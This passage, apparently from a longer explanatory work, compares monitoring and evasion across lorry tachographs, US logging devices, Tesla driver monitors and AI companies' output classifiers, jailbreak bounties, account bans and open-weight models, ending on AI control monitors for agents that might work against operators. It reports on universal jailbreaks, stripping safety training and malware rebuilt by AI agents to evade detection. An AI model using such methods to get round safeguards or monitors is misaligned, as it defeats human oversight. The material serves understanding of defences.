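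The smart tachograph records the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and at intervals in between, which makes it harder to give a false account of the journey. It also lets roadside officers read a few warning signs by radio from a moving lorry. European law does not allow automatic fines based on this signal, which only helps officers decide which lorries to stop.

Regulators could also make owners replace old equipment, which film studios could not do with DVD players. Owners of lorries in international traffic had to replace paper and ordinary digital tachographs with the second smart version by the end of 2024, and those with the first smart version had until August 2025, according to EU Reporter. Since July 1, 2026, vans of more than 2.5 tonnes that carry goods for hire across borders have needed the second smart version too, according to the European Labour Authority's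 *New EU rules for light commercial vehicles*.

### How much manipulation inspectors find

Nobody knows how many tachographs give false readings. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, or roughly 3%. Two European associations of police and inspection bodies told the European Commission informally that the British authorities had found fraud or manipulation in 10% to 20% of their roadside checks. Inspectors tend to stop lorries that look suspicious, so the rate among all lorries was probably lower. The Commission assumed 2%, but its figures were inconsistent. It counted about six million vehicles with tachographs, 2% of which is 120,000, yet it gave the number of offenders as 45,000.

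More recent figures count manipulation and misuse separately from device malfunctions. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) puts manipulation and misuse at 4% of roadside offences in 2019 and 2020, and 6% in 2021 and 2022. Applying these shares to the totals in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) gives about 54,000 offences among 4.1 million vehicles in the first period and 92,000 among 3.6 million in the second. The detected rate therefore doubled, from about 1.3 to 2.6 offences per 100 vehicles.

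Only 2% of the vehicles that inspectors checked had a smart tachograph, so this increase is not evidence against the device. The increase may not even mean that manipulation became more common. Manipulation and misuse made up 35% of the roadside offences found in the Netherlands, compared with the European average of 6%. Across all offences, inspectors found 0.08 per 100 working days checked in Latvia and 12.40 in Cyprus. Drivers' behaviour is unlikely to differ by a factor of 150, so much of the gap probably comes from how inspectors work.

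Inspectors also need training and equipment to read the records, so a better recorder has less effect if fewer people can check them. Between the two periods, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for analysing them fell from about 13,000 to 8,336.

EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) points out that remote checks should make each officer more productive. Suppose 2% of lorries have manipulated tachographs, and the radio signal flags 80% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. An officer would find 20 offenders by stopping 1,000 lorries at random, but about 246 by stopping 1,000 flagged lorries, because the flagged group contains 1.6 offenders for every 4.9 honest drivers. Detected manipulation would then rise twelvefold without any change in how many drivers cheat, so better monitoring may make these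 statistics look worse.

Penalties have to discourage destroying the evidence as well as breaking the rule. According to the European Parliament's *Road transport* (2018), enforcement officers reported that fines for missing records were much lower than fines for driving too long, which gave drivers a reason to hide incriminating records. European rules have classed missing records as a very serious infringement since 2017. Even so, the share of detected offences involving driving-time records rose from 24% in 2015 and 2016 to 27% in 2021 and 2022.

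### American logging devices and their makers

Since December 2017, most long-distance truck drivers in the United States have had to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. European tachographs need official approval before sale, but the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) let ELD makers certify their own products, which it then added to a public list. The agency did not test the hardware or software first, as trucking consultant Brandon Wiseman noted in comments quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking.

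Some device makers allegedly helped drivers break the rules. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* describes sworn statements from drivers at a 200-truck company, who said the provider of their device routinely edited its records to give them extra hours. Two of the 12 devices that FMCSA revoked in May 2026 shared an address and owner with that device.

Revocations have increased quickly. FMCSA revoked 21 devices in 2024 (FreightWaves, *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025*, 2025) and 38 in 2025 (FreightWaves, *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*, 2026). On November 12, 2026, it took 133 off the list, the most ever in a single day. It revoked 121, and the makers withdrew the other 12. According to Lockridge's *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (2026), FMCSA alleged that some providers had erased driving time on request or supplied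 false logs during roadside inspections. Some of the logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour.

These numbers mostly reflect how hard FMCSA was looking. They do not show that fraud more than tripled in a year, and some of the revoked devices may have had faults that didn't help anyone cheat. Each revocation also affects honest customers. Companies have 60 days to replace a revoked device, and drivers who use it after that risk being taken off the road, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). Blu-ray player makers had a similar problem when many customers shared the same key.

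In December 2025 FMCSA began to vet new devices before listing them. The earlier process had made it easier for a maker to register a revoked device again, so revocation was about as weak a penalty as banning a player who can buy a new account for $2. Wiseman (2025) observed in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process* that the change "continues to stop short" of the independent certification that Canada requires. By October 2026 the regulator was considering further changes (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA's Barrs*). In November the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, called for independent certification, better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*).

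### Whether approval before sale made the difference

European approval did not prevent manipulation, but evaders there usually had to get around the device's protections, often with help from a dishonest workshop. In the worst American cases, the provider was allegedly selling the evasion. Requiring approval before sale makes it harder for providers to do this, because they have to build a device that works, pay for testing and wait for the result, then repeat the process to return under another name.

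A test before sale might not catch a provider that edits records later, because the device could work correctly in the laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars had such software. An approval system therefore also needs surprise checks on devices in use, like the Dutch visits to workshops.

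Europe's system differs from the American one in design as well as approval. A sealed unit in the cab signs the record, so the haulier's office cannot rewrite it undetected, and public authorities issue the driver cards. American providers often store the records on their own servers. It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from approval and how much from design. Canada would be a better comparison, because its trucking industry is similar to the American one and many of the same trucks cross the border, but the comparison would work only if inspectors in both countries looked equally hard for false logs.

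More accurate records of driving time do not guarantee safer roads. A 2021 study by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small American trucking companies, which a new rule forced to install electronic logging devices (ELDs), with large companies that already had them. Violations of the hours limits fell among the small companies, but their accidents did not, and inspectors recorded more speeding and other unsafe driving. Drivers who could no longer exceed the limits apparently tried to cover the same distance in less time. ELDs measured hours well, but hours were only a proxy for the danger that regulators wanted to reduce.

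### Hands on the wheel as a sign of attention

Monitoring attention is harder than monitoring hours because attention cannot be measured directly. It became urgent with partial automation, which steers a car and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Tesla's version, Autopilot, came out in 2015 and originally checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring torque, the small turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel.

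A torque sensor can miss a driver who moves the wheel while reading a message, and can wrongly flag one who watches the road carefully but rests their hands too lightly to register. Other carmakers use touch-sensitive wheels, which detect a resting hand but not where the driver is looking. A camera that tracks the eyes or head measures attention more directly, because a driver who is looking at a phone cannot see the car ahead. It still can't detect when a driver staring at the road is thinking about something else.

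Sellers soon began offering devices that exploited the torque sensor's weakness. In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, ordered the company behind Autopilot Buddy, advertised as a way to reduce Tesla's reminders, to stop selling it there. NHTSA targeted the seller, as game companies do with cheats, because it could not realistically find every buyer. Similar products remained available online under other names.

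The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. It rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one (from Lexus) acceptable and none good. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take over, many gave reminders too late or too gently, and many let people use the system without a seat belt.

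### The recall of two million Teslas

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating crashes and had concluded that Tesla's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla fixed the cars with an over-the-air software update. It made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

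When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. At the same time, it opened a review of the recall. NHTSA counted about 20 further crashes in cars with the new software, and it had concerns after its own early tests. It also objected that part of the fix was optional and easy for drivers to undo.

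The 20 crashes alone do not show that the update failed. NHTSA would need to know how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot and how often they would have crashed without the update. A better test would compare crashes per mile on similar roads before and after the update, and check whether drivers looked at the road more.

### Fourteen drivers over four weeks

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the study that examines most closely how drivers adapt to reminders. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, with cameras recording their faces, their hands and the road. They covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders. The drives took place before the recall, when the car did not yet use its cabin camera to check attention.

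Autopilot first showed a message and a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, it added one beep and then two. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. The first two columns of figures below are estimated rates per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, and the last is a count.

| Week | Reminders that ended at the first stage | Reminders that escalated | Lockouts |
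|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

First-stage reminders became 26% more frequent and escalated ones 64% less frequent. The 64% figure is uncertain because there were so few escalations, and the 95% range for the fall is 23% to 83%. The lockouts are even weaker evidence, because one driver had 12 of the 16.

The study also found that torque was a poor measure of whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In 52% of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel before the reminder appeared. In about 3% of all cases, the driver met the torque requirement with a knee or another body part.

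### Learning to pay attention or learning the monitor

The reminders may have taught drivers to pay attention, and the threat of losing Autopilot may have deterred lapses. Drivers had far fewer long lapses by the fourth week, and even the person with 12 lockouts responded faster over time.

Alternatively, drivers may have learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. This would explain why first-stage reminders increased while escalations fell, and it fits the video better. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The shares spent looking away from both the road and the car's display, and on activities unrelated to driving, each rose by 9 points. After a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

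First-stage reminders got shorter by about 0.4 seconds, but the time drivers took to put a hand back on the wheel hardly changed (2.77 seconds in the first week and 2.81 in the fourth). Mueller and colleagues say in their summary that drivers learned to respond faster, but some of the reduction may have come from drivers who already had a hand on the wheel and had learned how to make the sensor detect it.

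The study's estimates also allow a rough calculation of how long reminders lasted in total. Per 1,000 miles, the sum is

$$262 \times 3.45 + 4.2 \times 15.64 \approx 970 \text{ seconds}$$

in the first week and

$$331 \times 3.08 + 1.5 \times 16.28 \approx 1{,}044 \text{ seconds}$$

in the fourth. Drivers did not spend less time being reminded, but that time came in more and shorter pieces. This could still be an improvement, because a single lapse of 20 seconds is probably more dangerous than five of four seconds. The calculation leaves out the time before each reminder, when the driver may already have been looking elsewhere.

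The second reading has more support, though the data have limits. The researchers analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side of them, so they did not measure attention over whole trips. They could not tell where drivers were looking in about a third of the first-stage cases, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The drivers were also getting used to a new car, and the study had no comparison group with a different monitor.

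On both readings, the monitor quickly changed behaviour. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if people learn that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that. Mueller and colleagues suggest earlier reminders, faster escalation and a system that becomes stricter with drivers who repeatedly look away. Stricter timing would shorten the lapses that drivers can get away with, even if they learned the new timing just as well.

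A companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist found that drivers were much more likely to use their phones or eat with the system on than when driving unassisted. Drivers in one of its three groups were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. IIHS reported that Volvo's software differed between the groups, but that the researchers could not tell whether this explained the differences in behaviour.

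Besides reminders, the way a car shares steering can help keep drivers involved. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that people used to systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to take the wheel in difficult situations than people used to systems that let them share the steering. The monitor has less to enforce if the car gives drivers a reason to keep steering.

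### Distraction warnings and looser monitoring by 2026

The European Union now requires driver monitoring in ordinary cars, with or without partial automation. New models have needed a distraction warning system since July 2024, and all new cars have needed one since July 7, 2026. The system must track the driver's gaze. Above 50 kilometres an hour, it must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds of looking down, for instance at a phone. A car going 130 kilometres an hour travels about 126 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 kilometres an hour, the limit is six seconds.

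This tracks attention much more closely than torque does, but a limit on single glances does not restrict repeated short ones. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, therefore also rewards systems that add up short glances away from the road. The European rules let drivers switch the warning off, although it comes back on at the next start. The rules also forbid the system to keep the data or pass it to anyone else. This protects privacy, but it rules out suspending a driver for a pattern of distraction over several weeks, as Tesla can. Because the warning is the only consequence, a driver who finds it annoying can press a button instead of buying a device to defeat it.

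Tesla has relaxed some of its driver monitoring. In 2024 it stopped asking drivers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more advanced system, to touch the wheel regularly as long as the cabin camera showed them watching the road. The camera gave a better indication of attention than wheel contact, which was a poor proxy. In December 2025, however, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Nearly all American states ban texting while driving, and Tesla still required drivers to supervise the car.

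Carmakers have a commercial reason to monitor drivers leniently. Partial automation is worth more to customers if they can do something else while it drives, and strict reminders make it less pleasant to use. DVD player manufacturers had a similar incentive to weaken region coding. Tachograph makers, by contrast, must all meet the same legal standard, so a haulier can't gain an advantage by ordering a lorry with a more lenient approved model. In the United States, NHTSA has so far acted on partial automation mainly through investigations and recalls, after drivers have learned what each company's monitor allows.

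## Output classifiers and account enforcement at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

A company that hosts an AI model runs both the model and the monitor on its own servers, whereas a carmaker installs its monitor in a car that somebody else owns. The AI company's users only send requests and receive answers. The company can read every exchange, stop an answer halfway through and replace a monitor for all users at once. Few of the monitors described so far had all of these advantages.

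### From a single prompt to an account

In 2023 most hosted models relied mainly on their own training, which had taught them to decline dangerous requests. People soon found jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and companies added further layers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the monitoring now works roughly like this:

1. A classifier checks the user's prompt.
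2. The model may decline to answer.
3. A classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.
4. Software and investigators look for patterns across many requests.
5. Staff or automated systems warn, suspend or ban the account.

The later steps have more evidence. One question about a software flaw is usually innocent, but hundreds of questions about one company's servers in a single night may not be. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with hashes of known child abuse material, much as an anti-cheat scanner looks for known cheats. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the American clearing house for such material (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

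### Written rules and synthetic examples

The best-documented output classifiers are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, permitted content included explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while forbidden content included how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

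A language model without safety training then wrote questions for each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers produced more examples by rewording and translating these, and added simulated attacks and a large pool of ordinary requests. They trained two classifiers on this data, one of which read the prompt. The other read the answer as it appeared and, after every word or part of a word, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

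With this method, a company can respond to a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new examples, before anyone has misused the model in that way. Valve's VACnet, by contrast, learned from thousands of human verdicts on real matches. The weakness of synthetic data is that it covers only what the rule writers anticipate or the example-writing model generates.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. The first was a prototype that 405 invited people could attack for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). They sought a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field, which makes it a kind of class break. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about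 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

The second version was practical. It blocked more than 95% of simulated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's training alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7%. These attacks were automated; the thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype, which was much stricter. When Anthropic let the public attack a newer version for a week in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, and at least one of them had a universal jailbreak.

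One report on the prototype had also looked like a complete success, but the researchers traced the result to the surrounding software, which kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Partial protection may be worth more than it seems when a dangerous project has many steps. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. If a project needs ten such answers and an evader has an independent 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting them all is

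$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%.$$

Sharma and colleagues used a similar model and called it illustrative. An evader's real chance of success could be much higher, because they can fill gaps from other sources, and someone who gets past the classifier once has probably learned something that helps the next time.

### A cheaper second generation

Adding 24% to the computation for every answer gives a company a reason to protect fewer of its models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this overhead with a linear probe, a small calculation on the numbers the model already produces internally as it writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The final score gives the two nearly equal weight. Because a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, the probe can flag traffic on weaker evidence. The mistakes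 of the probe and a separate classifier also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the second check more useful.

Other companies use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little computation discarded most of the material. OpenAI also starts with a fast filter that identifies sensitive topics.

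Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if, for more than five of eight questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, checking prompts and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
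| One classifier that judges answers together with prompts | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is large and hard to dispute. If the earlier design still added about 24% to the cost of an answer, the new one adds less than 1%. The gain in strength is less certain. In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious flaw in the final system, after 30 hours. At the earlier design's rate they would have found 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would have been

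$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 12\%.$$

The test questions also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

A bounty can also miss what more capable attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

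A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million exchanges. If only one exchange in a million is dangerous, at least 99.8% of those refusals are mistakes. Rare cheating leads to wrong bans for the same reason. That share of mistakes would be unacceptable for account bans, but a wrongly refused user loses only an answer, so a company can block on much weaker evidence than it needs for a ban.

### The suspension of Fable 5

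In April 2026 Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone less than three months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that model on June 9 in two versions, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, for the public.

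Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing one. When they flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Paid outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic did not expect to prevent such jailbreaks completely, but wanted them to be slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

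Within three days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 it imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. Public access returned on July 1.

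Measured by the time to the first known break, Fable 5's safeguards did very badly, but the break seems to have caused almost no harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing this, but outsiders can check its claims on other companies' models.

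The repair was fast by historical standards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the models were available again less than three weeks after the order. By comparison, the Blu-ray authority had to give manufacturers ninety days' notice before it could revoke a single player's keys. In exchange for the speed, Anthropic's users got more false alarms during routine programming.

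Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only those requests and not dangerous ones. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) described one drawback in the next version, Fable 5.1, which scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on a programming benchmark because the hacking safeguards had been triggered by tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but it counted only uses that the classifier was not meant to block, which excludes harmless requests inside the safety margin.

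A provider can shrink the margin as its classifiers improve. At first, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions because Anthropic preferred a crude classifier to a delay of weeks or months. Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

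Anthropic also tried hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an apology explaining that Anthropic did this because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Valve keeps quiet about what it detects for the same reason. Anthropic decided that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible, accepting more false positives. An honest programmer who gets a poor answer needs to know whether the model or a safeguard is responsible.

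### One model with two sets of safeguards

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again the same model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms from the technical documentation that only the safeguards differ, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

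A classifier that reads only the text of a request cannot distinguish a hospital's security team from a criminal if both ask, in the same words, for help finding a way into the hospital's network. Valve's server similarly could not distinguish a careful cheater from an honest player with identical play. Tiered access addresses this problem by checking who is asking, which adds information that the request does not contain.

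The public seems to lose little from the safeguards for most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. The difference should be far larger in hacking and protein design, where Anthropic lists only Mythos's results.

Vetting also has to work for the people who need access. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a wider programme in August. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu reports also joining OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. A large bank can document its security work more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software, though both may need the same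 help.

AI companies verify the customer, but someone else may be using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets its programs use Claude, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key for a model with fewer safeguards would be worth more, much as strict hardware bans make stolen game accounts more valuable.

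### Bans, returns and shared warnings

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. The total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse because it includes accounts banned for breaching the terms of service and accounts of people in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. A separate Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts with enough evidence to study in detail.

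Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. In its best-known case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It closed accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. The group had targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few, so enforcement ended the campaign too late to prevent all the harm.

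The September 2026 report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it discovered.

Evaders come back after companies close their accounts. OpenAI closed accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian influence operation, in August 2024 and reported closing more in June 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic described distillation campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

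As in games, the deterrent effect of a ban depends on the price of a new account. Testers in the study by Cunningham and colleagues made about 114 attempts an hour, so the one who found the serious flaw after 30 hours might have made about 3,400. If a provider closed an account after every 100 suspicious attempts, an equally skilled evader would need 34 accounts, which would cost $68 at $2 each or $1,700 at $50 each. Neither sum would stop a state, but each closed account gives investigators another chance to connect the attempts. OpenAI has also made accounts harder to replace. Since April 2025 it has required organisations to verify an identity before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface, and one identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

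Companies share some of what they learn. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate, and publishes technical details that help others recognise the same group. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. But someone banned by one AI company can usually still open an account with another, whereas PunkBuster's central bans could exclude a cheater from many game servers.

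After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

The government's response to the Amazon finding was severe, but Anthropic says the scale would have rated the finding low on the first criterion. Anthropic has published a draft and invited researchers to submit jailbreaks for review.

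AI may also make evaders faster. The September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The group was evading ordinary security software, but game companies have the same problem with fixed signatures, and automation removes much of the labour that used to slow evaders down.

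### Reading private conversations

A provider has to store requests to find an attack spread over many of them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers who previously had nothing stored. It says it does not train models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

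Those customers may include law firms and hospitals. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* observed that retention brings safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". Anthropic already answers legal demands for user data, and it can hand over only the data it has kept. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company's own account of how it uses the data it collects, as they did with Blizzard's Warden in 2005.

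Anthropic is developing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was not yet available when Mythos 5.2 came out. It would run automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's systems. This would protect privacy better, but the provider would lose part of its main advantage because the customer would control the machines that hold the evidence.

Banned users can appeal, but Anthropic decides the appeals itself. In the second half of 2025 it received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of the appeals and 0.12% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be much higher, since many people won't bother to appeal if they can open another account, and a reviewer may repeat the original error. If only one wrongly banned user in ten appealed successfully, there were about 17,000 mistaken bans. For a business that has built its product on Claude,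 a ban lasting even a few days could be far more serious than losing a game account.

### When a single success is enough

A game publisher can accept a crack that arrives after most customers have paid, but instructions for making a weapon remain useful long after they are obtained. Someone who has them can save and share them, and a new classifier or a ban will not get them back. The time until the first serious break therefore matters much more for this kind of misuse than for a multiplayer game, where a cheat has to work again in the next match.

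A provider that closes a hacker's account and repairs its classifier can't undo earlier data thefts, but it prevents some later attacks because the hacker needs a model's help again for each new target. Delaying attacks also gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, which was the purpose of giving them Mythos first.

The protection is also temporary, and the provider does not control how long it lasts. A classifier on a hosted model keeps a dangerous ability from the public only until someone can get it elsewhere. If an open-weight model catches up after eight months, even a perfect classifier delays public access by only eight months. Distillation can shorten that delay, which is one reason Fable's classifiers screen for it.

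### Models that anyone can run

The user of an open-weight model has the whole system, so the developer has no account to close and can't see the user's exchanges with the model. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and copies already downloaded keep working. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can't detect a breach on a private computer. This is the man-at-the-end problem in its purest form. Anyone who stole the weights of a hosted model would be in the same position as these users, so a provider has to guard its weights as carefully as Intel should have guarded the HDCP master secret.

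The safety training in an open-weight model is easy to remove. In 2023 researchers removed most of it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Once someone publishes the altered model, nobody else has to repeat the work, just as one unprotected copy of a film could supply everyone.

Developers can still leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in 2025 by filtering texts related to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted relearning this knowledge when trained on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such texts, and the filtering did little harm to their other abilities. Valorant's server uses the same principle when it withholds an opponent's position from a player's computer. The protection is weaker for AI models because a model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it, and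 removing one body of facts is much easier than removing a general skill such as programming.

Companies that rent out computers can also keep some monitoring in place. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could run classifiers and close accounts as Anthropic does. The company could no longer monitor a customer who moved to a less careful host or bought the hardware.

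There are strong reasons to publish weights anyway. Researchers can study a model's inner workings and repeat each other's experiments, and a hospital can process patient records without sending them to anyone. Small companies can adapt a model without asking permission or depending on one supplier. When Fable 5 disappeared for nearly three weeks in June 2026, its users, including some defenders fixing their own software, could do nothing about it, while everyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could keep using that model.

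In July 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, advised against restricting the open weights of the models then available because there was insufficient evidence of additional danger, and recommended that the government keep watching for it. The additional danger of an open-weight model depends on how much it lets people do beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. If that difference is small, withholding the weights deprives researchers and businesses of a great deal and prevents little harm. But nobody can reverse the release of a model that gives many people a new way to cause mass casualties, so a provider that is unsure can host the model first and publish the weights later.

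## Monitoring AI agents that may evade, 2024 to 2026

Account bans and output classifiers mostly target people who misuse a model. A model working as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task with little supervision, can also break rules its user wanted it to follow. Developers therefore run AI control monitors, which watch an agent's actions in case it works against its operators.

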